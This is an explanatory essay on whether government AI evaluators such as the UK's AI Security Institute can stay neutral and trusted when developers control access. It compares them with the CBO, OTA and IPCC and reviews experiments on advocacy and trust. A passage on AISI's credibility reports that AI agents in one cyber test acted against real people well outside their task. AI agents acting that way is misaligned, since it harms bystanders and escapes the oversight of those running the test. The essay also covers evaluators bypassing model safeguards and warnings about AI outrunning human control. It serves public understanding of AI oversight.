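# Can government AI evaluators be neutral and trusted when developers supply the evidence?

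## Government AI evaluation offices and what makes their findings credible

A government AI evaluation office is a public body that tests AI systems, or assesses evidence about them, and reports on their capabilities and risks. The British government founded the first one, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The British and American offices have no authority over the companies whose systems they test, so they depend on those companies to grant access voluntarily. They also leave it to others to decide what to do about the results. The hope is that people will see an office with no policy to promote as neutral and believe its findings, but there is a worry that most of what it knows comes from the companies it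 is judging.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company said could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to a small group of users, including AISI, according to *Cyber Security*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. Sceptics replied that Anthropic was exaggerating. They had an obvious reason for suspicion, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Epoch AI later reviewed the dispute in *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities*.

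*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests that AISI ran itself. In capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden "flag", Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the office estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of industrial control systems. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

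On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two ministers wrote to the country's business leaders, citing AISI and warning that the threat to their companies was changing (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). *Ministers on AI threats* (Rowe) quotes their summary of AISI's finding, which was that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had tested before. A company director reading the letter could not run Mythos Preview herself, so she had to trust that AISI had tested it well and that Anthropic had given AISI the model it said it had.

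### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do by giving it tasks under set conditions and scoring the results. A risk assessment estimates how likely that capability is to lead to harm, and how much, given who could get hold of the system and what defences stand in their way. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses the term "risk modelling" for mapping the path from a capability to harm, such as from a coding skill to an attack on a power grid. The staff concede in the paper that without this modelling they cannot turn test results into assessments of risk.

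AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a late-2026 test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had planted no route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two Astra models took control of the network's research section in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to do it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

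That result shows what the models can do, but it does not establish how much danger British companies are in, because the models ran with their safeguards disabled, nobody was defending the network, and the network had none of the cloud services that most real organisations use. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, did assess that danger. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided. He was drawing on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, which AISI's test had not measured.

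### From request to report

A pre-deployment evaluation, done before the developer releases the model, starts with the office choosing which model to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best then available. It used the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide to identify them, and admitted that this could miss other risky systems. The office then asks the developer for access, and the two agree on terms, such as how much time the testers get and what they may publish.

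Next, the evaluators work out how harm could happen and choose tests to match. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like ones a novice would write. Evaluators can't safely test some abilities directly, so they set a harmless substitute task and then have to show that it is a good proxy for the real one.

AISI planned its tests in tiers, starting with automated tests. A second language model marks many of the answers using experts' marking schemes. This tier takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and writing up. If something worrying turns up, staff spend another week or two devising prompts and attacks by hand. The most thorough tier takes several weeks. Domain experts probe the model, and researchers may run an uplift study, which compares people who have the AI's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.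 AISI described this plan as an ideal it was working towards. Outside testers can get far less time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

Evaluators try to bring out the most a model can do, a process they call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, train the model further, bypass its safeguards, and build software that lets it browse the internet or manage files. The results depend heavily on how much effort they put in. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A success is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task in those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers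 stopped early. Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they later score will also overestimate the model's ability, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

After testing, the office compares the scores with those of humans or earlier models and reports its findings. The developer may get feedback in time to strengthen weak safeguards. The office also gives governments and the public the findings it judges safe to share. It does not certify systems. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper in which UK ministers set up the office, ruled out declaring any system "safe" and gave the office no responsibility for release decisions.

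### AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It succeeded an earlier government taskforce and describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI through testing, research and information sharing. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers created it without legislation. They said from the start that it was not a regulator, and it cannot make a developer hand over a model, change one or hold one back. Rost adds that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament when a developer refuses. In October 2026 its staff were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, with access that The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes to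 voluntary agreements.

The American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As CAISI, it tested models for national-security risks and worked on guidelines for industry. It did this through voluntary agreements with developers and had no power to compel them. Its annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's, by the figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

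The EU AI Office is a regulator that the European Commission set up internally in 2024 to apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Rost describes it as part of a larger structure that includes an AI Board, a Scientific Panel and national authorities in the member states. The AI Act lets the office demand information from developers, backed by fines, while AISI and CAISI can only request information and report their findings.

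### Credibility and trust

An office's findings are credible to the degree that an audience has good reason to believe them, and trusted if the audience does believe them. People can disbelieve careful work or believe a careless office that sounds confident, so evidence of trust is weak evidence of credibility, and vice versa.

Four accounts of the Mythos result show how differently people can interpret the same tests. AISI called the model "a step up" over its predecessors. The ministers' letter described this as "substantially more capable". A week later Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, though Ofcom too saw a clear escalation. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* concluded that the question was still unsettled.

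Audiences also have different reasons for believing or doubting an evaluation office's findings. Legislators need something they can act on and mostly cannot assess the technical work. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee what AISI had concluded about AI progress outrunning human control. He included AISI's qualification that it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He had also asked AISI to publish the letter he was quoting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) went online the same afternoon. Committee members could therefore at least compare his account with the original, while most of the public will have seen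 only the headlines.

Developers are best placed to spot mistakes in findings about their own models, and they have the most to gain or lose from pointing them out. Rivals may see a competitor's strong result as free publicity, or as a reason for governments to restrict the whole industry. Other governments have to ask whose interests the office serves. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries that November, two months after press reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

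### Three conditions of credibility

Any of these audiences has good reason to believe a finding if the office is competent and free from pressure, and if other people can check what it found.

AISI has a fair claim to competence. It has run the same cyber tests since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. But the science of evaluation is young. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that with groups of autonomous agents "it's a mess". AISI has also made mistakes. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists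 what it changed before resuming most of them, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. In the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Both errors are public because AISI disclosed them, which should raise a reader's confidence in its account of its results, though the errors should somewhat lower confidence in any single result.

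Freedom from pressure is harder for outsiders to judge. The UK government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and AISI's staff are civil servants whom no developer pays. But evaluators can face pressure even without money or threats. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. A public office that hopes to test the next model has the same incentive, and it also answers to politicians. AISI's founding paper gave it the additional purpose of enabling wider adoption of AI in Britain, so its parent department has reason to welcome some findings more than others.

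In 2023, the government complained that nobody outside the AI companies could verify the companies' own test results. AISI has partly addressed this problem in its own work by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use and describing The Last Ones in a research paper. But outsiders would also need the model to repeat the test, and only a select group had Mythos Preview when AISI published its result. An ordinary customer could not repeat the Zero Energy test either, because the Astra models ran without the safeguards that apply in public use. Outsiders can examine AISI's reasoning, but for now they have to take many of its observations on trust.

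The conditions also conflict with one another. Early access to an unreleased model makes an office more competent, since its staff learn things that nobody else outside the company knows, but it also makes the office dependent on the developer and leaves fewer people able to check the result.

An office that gives no policy advice depends more than other bodies do on the credibility of its findings. AISI ended its Mythos report by telling organisations to install security updates and control who can access their systems, but took no position on whether the government should restrict the model. A regulator whose science people doubt can still enforce the law, and a campaign group can get a number wrong and still have a good argument. An office like AISI has only its findings to offer, and developers decide whether to share a model with it at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the office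 as relying on the companies' goodwill. If a developer supplied a weaker version of a model or left out an important document, the published report might look the same. If this came out later, readers would have reason to doubt the office's earlier reports too, because they could not tell which had the same flaw.

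## How a rule against policy recommendations works

An office that makes no recommendations handles only part of a policy decision. Someone outside the office, usually a minister or a legislative committee, chooses the question. The office gathers evidence and reports what it found, with a range or a statement of confidence where the evidence is weak. It may also describe what would probably happen under several policies ("if the government does X, expect Y"). It does not say which outcome is worth having, how much money or delay would be fair, or which policy to adopt. Ministers or legislators make those judgements, and voters can punish them for the result.

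The UK government gave AISI this role in 2023, arguing that governments need to understand AI better before they can regulate it well. One common defence of the arrangement is that unelected scientists have no mandate to weigh the public's safety against its money. Another is that people who disagree about policy can all use findings from an office that has taken no side. It isn't obvious that they trust such an office more, so researchers have tested this by experiment.

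### One finding in three forms

Suppose an office tests Heron, an invented model, on a simulated hospital network. It could report the bare finding:

> Heron took control of the simulated network in 6 of 20 attempts. The best earlier model succeeded once in 20. The network had no active defenders, so we cannot say how often Heron would succeed against a real hospital.

It could turn the finding into a set of options:

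> If the developer releases Heron on schedule, attackers and hospitals will get it on the same day. If the developer waits 60 days and gives hospitals early access, they can fix their weaknesses first, but other customers will go two months without Heron. If the developer sells only to vetted customers, fewer attackers will have Heron, though some small clinics may fail the vetting.

Or it could make a recommendation:

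> The government should ask the developer to delay Heron's release by 60 days.

The tests alone are not enough to get from the first version to the third. Suppose the office estimates that immediate release would raise the chance of a major hospital shutdown during those 60 days from 1% to 3%, that early access would prevent the increase, and that ministers value the harm of a shutdown at £500 million. Delay then prevents an expected £10 million of harm (two percentage points of £500 million), so it is worthwhile if it costs other customers £6 million but not if it costs them £15 million. A minister who values the harm at £1 billion would want the delay in both cases, even if all the ministers agree with the office about what Heron did.

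Choosing which options to list also takes judgement. The list leaves out paying hospitals to hire more security staff, and a reader who sees three options will tend to pick one of them. Even the finding depends on someone's decision to simulate a hospital rather than a bank, and philosophers have argued that no finding is entirely free of value judgements. The rule therefore removes one large judgement from the office's work but leaves smaller ones.

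### The Congressional Budget Office

The best-known office of this kind is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost. Congress created it in 1974 to have an alternative to the executive branch's figures. Many of its reports set out options for changing a programme or a tax, with the cost, benefits and drawbacks of each, and leave the choice to Congress.

The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) practice of not making recommendations goes back to its first director, the economist Alice Rivlin. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which set up the office, does not forbid them. The practice suits an office that serves committees of both parties. If CBO had endorsed one party's health plan, the other party would have little reason to accept its next estimate. This matters because control of Congress often changes hands.

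Under the Act, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director for a four-year term. They must consider the Budget Committees' suggestions and disregard party affiliation. Either chamber can dismiss the director by a vote. Federal departments must give the director the data that the office needs, unless disclosure would break the law. AISI has no such right over the companies it assesses. But CBO's right covers only government bodies, and it too depends on published data and consultation with outsiders, including industry representatives, for much of what it knows about private markets.

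CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it produces 600 to 800 of these estimates a year. Its analysts take the bill as written and work out how people would respond, such as how many would claim a new benefit. They aim for a figure in the middle of the range of likely outcomes and explain its basis. CBO calls these estimates "only advisory", and the Budget Committees can choose whether to use them to enforce spending limits.

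An office that makes no recommendations can also shape a law through private exchanges before the bill is public. Committee staff ask CBO for preliminary figures on a range of possible provisions, and members sometimes change a proposal after seeing them. CBO keeps these figures confidential until the proposal is public, and they do not go through the review that a formal estimate gets.

Politicians attack CBO anyway. In 1994 its director, Robert Reischauer, angered Democrats by ruling that the insurance premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look much more like a tax. In 2017 CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that anyone looking to CBO for accuracy was looking in the wrong place. In July of that year, 116 members of the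 House voted for an unsuccessful amendment to abolish 89 CBO jobs. In 2025 the White House accused CBO of partisan bias after it projected that President Trump's tax bill would add more than $2 trillion to deficits.

Most of the critics in these disputes supported a bill that had just received an unfavourable estimate, and they belonged to whichever party had written it. That is some evidence that CBO does not favour one side, though poor estimates could also draw complaints from both parties. Because of the rule, Spicer could attack CBO's accuracy but couldn't point to a health policy that CBO wanted instead.

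### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had created a similar body for science, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), two years earlier. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congressional committee heads requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, split evenly between the parties, had to approve them. OTA's staff typically explained a technology, set out several policy options, and gave the arguments for and against each without choosing one.

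OTA's most famous dispute shows how easily a technical judgement can become a policy recommendation. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a background paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". That the prospect was remote is a technical finding, but saying it should not be the basis of national policy is close to a recommendation. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused. The Pentagon would probably have been just as angry if Carter had only called the prospect remote, since that finding alone undermined what the President had promised the public.

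Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Newt Gingrich's new Republican majority wanted smaller government and began by cutting Congress's own staff. OTA cost $22 million a year, which Transformer puts at about $45 million in today's money, so closing it saved very little. Critics also said that its reports came too late to affect the relevant votes and that other bodies could do the same work.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA adopted neutrality as a strategy for surviving among committees with rival interests. The strategy worked while both parties wanted the office to exist, but it gave neither a strong reason to defend it. CBO survived the same Congress's enthusiasm for cuts, probably because Congress could not run its budget process without cost estimates, whereas it could pass a law on any technology without reading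 OTA's report. The comparison suggests that being needed protects an AI evaluation office more than being neutral does, but British law doesn't require anyone to wait for a finding from AISI.

### The climate panel's formula and its AI successors

The UN's environment and weather agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its volunteer scientists assess published research and do no testing of their own. The IPCC has described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", a phrase that AI bodies now borrow. Its governing principles are a little less absolute, since they require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" but allow authors to deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies.

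In practice the rule produces conditional statements. In 2015 governments asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC reported in 2018 that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It did not say that governments should hold warming to 1.5°C. Campaigners and newspapers nonetheless dropped the condition and turned the result into a recommendation, in the form of a twelve-year deadline for saving the planet.

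Silke Beck and Martin Mahony criticized the formula in *The politics of anticipation* (2018), arguing that the choice of scenarios is itself political. Many scenarios that met the temperature targets assumed that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the carbon. The panel's reports didn't recommend this, but by including it so often they helped make an unproven technology look like a normal part of climate policy. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), Martin Kowarsch and Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the panel's group on cutting emissions, proposed that assessors map several routes along with the values and side effects each involves, so that readers could see what they were choosing.

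Governments also edit the panel's summaries, which they approve line by line. Neutral wording doesn't always keep a finding in the summary if governments object to its policy implications. In 2014, some of them objected to charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts contained no advice, but middle-income countries could see what rich ones might ask of them next. The panel dropped the charts from the summary and left the data in the full report.

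The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, applies a similar rule to AI. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with a mandate to summarise the science and leave policy and regulatory recommendations to others. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may impose useless rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for better evidence. It also describes safety practices and the evidence for each, without telling any government which to require. AISI provides the report's secretariat, so an institute that tests models also helps to run the main international summary of what such tests mean.

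The UN General Assembly used almost the same words as the IPCC when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It asked the panel's 40 members for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report to present to a new international dialogue on AI governance, so the panel may not say what governments should do. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, which excludes one of the uses that worries people most.

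### Where AI evaluation offices draw the line

AISI follows the rule most visibly in its general reports. When it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The department's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, listed measurements instead. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023, and the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also noted that AISI had been careful not to present these results as advice to Westminster.

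AISI does give other kinds of advice. It tells developers how to strengthen their safeguards, and it has told ordinary organisations to install security updates. It refrains from recommending what governments should require or forbid, so "no recommendations" is too broad a description of what it does. The distinction is reasonable, since installing security updates is not a matter of political dispute.

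AISI is also reluctant to give a verdict that a company could use as permission. In a paper from before its renaming in 2025, it explained that the science was "too nascent" for an evaluator to assure anyone that a system is safe. Yet in the same paper, its staff described work on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". They hoped to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. Once such a threshold exists, "the model scored above the line" is still a finding, but readers also know what action is supposed to follow.

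The American centre has worked closer to its government's policies. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models, and that September it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added the policy conclusion in the announcement, calling reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Officials can therefore follow the rule in a technical report while a politician breaks it by making a policy recommendation on the same web page.

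Sometimes the same person works for an evaluator and advises the government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described Jade Leung as both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. A government can properly take advice from someone who understands the tests. But the public can learn very little about what AISI's senior staff recommend in private from a promise that its publications contain no recommendations.

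### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

The hardest case so far is the letter to the Prime Minister from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The four-page letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes the directors as writing that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them "on the current course". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

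UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, says that signs of self-improvement may become available only after it has begun. The directors added that several authorities and AI companies themselves were warning that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds. They also knew of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of coverage by the broadcaster ntv.

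All of these statements are findings or forecasts. In the reported passages, the directors don't ask for a law, a treaty or a pause in development, so on this evidence the letter stops short of policy advice. But it goes well beyond reporting test results. AISI can measure how long a cyber task a model can finish. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. But nobody can measure whether AI will escape human control, so the directors had to judge that from trends and incomplete evidence. This is presumably why they said how uncertain they were. By writing "on the current course", they also invited the reader to think about changing course, though they left him to decide how.

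Andy Burnham supplied the policy within a day, which looks much like the division of labour the rule intends. He read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, and announced a cabinet committee on the subject, which he would chair. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for the compact: people must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

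However, Burnham's office left the qualification "highly uncertain" out of its press release, in which he warns that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The release also attributes his view to recent conversations with AISI and with the heads of AI companies. The letter is public but the conversations are not, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI suggested any of the guardrails privately. One of the four guardrails, independent checking of developers, would also create more work for AISI, whose warning prompted it. That does not make the warning wrong, but AISI could have an interest in the policy even if it never recommended it.

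Burnham had treated AI as a side issue when he became prime minister in July, but he was now taking personal charge of it. The letter probably contributed to this change, though it is hard to say how much. A cyberattack had knocked out services at the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The attack would have made any warning about AI more persuasive that week. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

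Burnham also gave AISI a task that fits the rule less well. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. A standard for measuring a model's hacking ability would extend AISI's present work, but a standard for what developers must do once a model passes a certain level would be a policy recommendation in technical language. Downing Street did not specify which kind it wanted. It asked AI companies to work with AISI on the standards, so assessed developers may help write the terms of their own assessment. AISI could keep to the rule by setting out several possible standards, with the costs of each, and leaving governments to choose. If it publishes a single draft, other governments will reasonably take it as Britain's proposal.

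### Objections to the rule and the replies to them

A commissioner who wants a particular answer can often get it by choosing the question. CBO estimates the cost of each bill as written, so a sponsor can reduce the official cost by adding an expiry date that he hopes a later Congress will remove. Congress set the 2001 tax cuts to expire after 2010. In Britain, ministers changed AISI's questions when they changed its name. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered the same day, Kyle defended the neutrality of AISI's scientists, saying that its staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", but he also told them which subjects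 to leave alone. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the change as a move towards using AI in defence, and warned that such systems carry security risks of their own.

Defenders of the rule reply that somebody has to choose the questions, and that elected ministers have a better claim than scientists. Scientists who picked their own topics would also be making policy, but voters couldn't remove them. An office can limit the damage by answering related questions too. For example, CBO regularly shows what would happen under alternative policies, so readers can see what a temporary tax cut would cost if it did not expire.

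I find this reply convincing for CBO and much less so for AISI.

 

The majority and the minority in Congress can both request CBO's reports, so if one side avoids a question, the other may still ask it. AISI, by contrast, answers to ministers. When the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons asked to meet the institute in July, nobody confirmed the request until September, and the committee's chair had to write to de Zoete to press for urgent arrangements.

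Another objection is that some findings leave only one sensible response. If an evaluator reports that a model gives novices working instructions for a biological weapon, readers will conclude without being told that unrestricted release would be a bad idea. Defenders of the rule answer that readers must still judge what matters and what a remedy is worth. The reactions to AI's recent progress support them. Burnham wants an international compact. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive whom ITPro interviewed about Burnham's warning, wants Britain to make transparency a condition of operating there. Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails in September, the Associated Press reports. He was not responding to AISI's letter, but his position shows that a government can see the same technological progress and choose the opposite policy.

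The defence of the rule gets weaker as the stakes rise and people disagree less about values. Almost everyone wants to prevent a biological attack, so in the weapons case the finding nearly amounts to a recommendation to act, and leaving the recommendation out is mostly a formality. The rule still has some use because there is more than one way to prevent an attack. A biologist who can show that the instructions work may know little about whether a ban, a delay or a stronger safeguard would stop them from spreading.

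Finally, people can take silence for approval. Developers often mention AISI's testing in the documents they publish with a new model. A customer who learns that a government institute tested the model and raised no public objection may conclude that the government thinks it is safe. Accurate statements can create this impression, as the coverage of the trends report shows. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the headline in Computer Weekly was that safeguards were improving, which was also true.

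AISI replies that it has always refused to certify systems and has explained why. A stricter office could also state in every report which dangers it did not test for, and that publishing the report implies no view on whether the model should be released. Some critics would prefer to give the release decision to a separate regulator, so that the public would know whose approval to look for. Until Britain has one, a developer can release a model that AISI has tested without any public body having to say whether it should be released.

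## Whether staying out of policy advice increases trust

Researchers have run experiments to test whether experts gain trust by staying out of policy. They show people an invented scientist or a real journal, either with or without a political statement. They assign the versions at random, so a difference in trust too large to be chance must come from what the readers saw.

In these experiments, a scientist might get political by recommending a policy such as a carbon tax, endorsing a candidate such as Joe Biden, or showing which side he is on by filling his feed with jokes about Republicans. AISI's rule is about policy recommendations. Its staff are civil servants, so they already have to stay out of party politics.

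### A climate scientist on Facebook

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography and one Facebook post of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The posts reflected six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Wilson could discuss policy options, urge people to act, or recommend something specific. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that readers became more suspicious of him only when he took a position on building new nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate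 without harming their own or their colleagues' credibility.

The experiment could have missed a small loss. If the team divided its 1,235 participants evenly, only about 200 people saw each level of advocacy, and the experiment would miss a real drop of a fifth of a standard deviation about half the time. The standard deviation measures the spread of people's ratings, about two thirds of which usually fall within one standard deviation of the average. But a large loss from ordinary policy advice looks unlikely, at least for a climate scientist.

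### A journal that endorsed a candidate

Endorsing a candidate damaged trust far more. The scientific journal *Nature* backed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised President Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

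Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Zhang also offered all participants a choice of sources for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37% of Trump supporters who had read about the redesign asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

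Zhang did not test whether the journal would have kept its readers' trust if it had criticised Trump's record without endorsing Biden. This matters because an evaluation office may have to publish findings that embarrass a government. If the criticism caused most of the loss of trust, a rule against recommendations would do little to protect trust in the office.

### Scientists who show their politics

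Scientists can also lose credibility by showing their politics online. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg analysed Twitter posts by 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found that many expressed political views. They then showed invented academic profiles with different political leanings to 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists. In an early round with 1,700 people, participants rated the credibility of each academic and their research from 1 to 10, according to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds*. They also rated how willing they were to read an opinion piece by that academic. Politically neutral academics were rated the most credible, and stronger political posts lowered ratings more.

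These results are a good reason for AISI's staff to keep their party politics off social media. They are weak evidence on whether AISI should advise ministers to delay a model's release, because a reader can disagree with that advice without concluding that its author is on the other political side.

### Findings with and without a recommendation

The closest test of the rule compares findings alone with the same findings plus a recommendation. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test, run in late 2015 with 2,453 American adults matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each participant read a newspaper article by Dr Wilson, who was presented as an expert on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version described only the dangers. Another also called for a law that few people would mind, and a third called for a more divisive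 one instead. In the flu articles, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the divisive one was to require every American to get a flu shot each year.

Participants then rated Wilson on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. The table shows how much his average rating changed, on an eight-point scale, compared with the version that contained only findings. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

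| Topic | Mild recommendation | Divisive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Wilson lost credibility in one case out of eight and gained it in three. The loss, about a quarter of a standard deviation, came from the compulsory flu shot, which a separate group of 202 people had rated the most controversial proposal. Kotcher's participants had likewise objected only to nuclear power. These results suggest that people don't much mind recommendations in general but lose trust over particular ones.

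The comparison has a flaw, though, because in the versions with a recommendation Wilson also told readers that research showed his remedy to be simple, cheap and effective. Some readers may have rated him higher for offering a solution, which an office could also do by setting out options without choosing one.

This evidence suggests that AISI risks little trust by telling organisations to install security updates, which resembles the hand-washing signs. It would risk more by calling for a ban on a popular model, which is closer to the compulsory flu shot.

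A more recent experiment also found a small gain from advocacy. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, surveyed 996 Dutch adults in January 2025 about a text on replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, an invented professor explained the effects on city temperatures. In the other, he also told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. He scored slightly higher for credibility when he advocated, though every group's average was between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale. The clearest gain was in how sensitive he seemed, while ratings of his expertise and trustworthiness were about the same in both versions.

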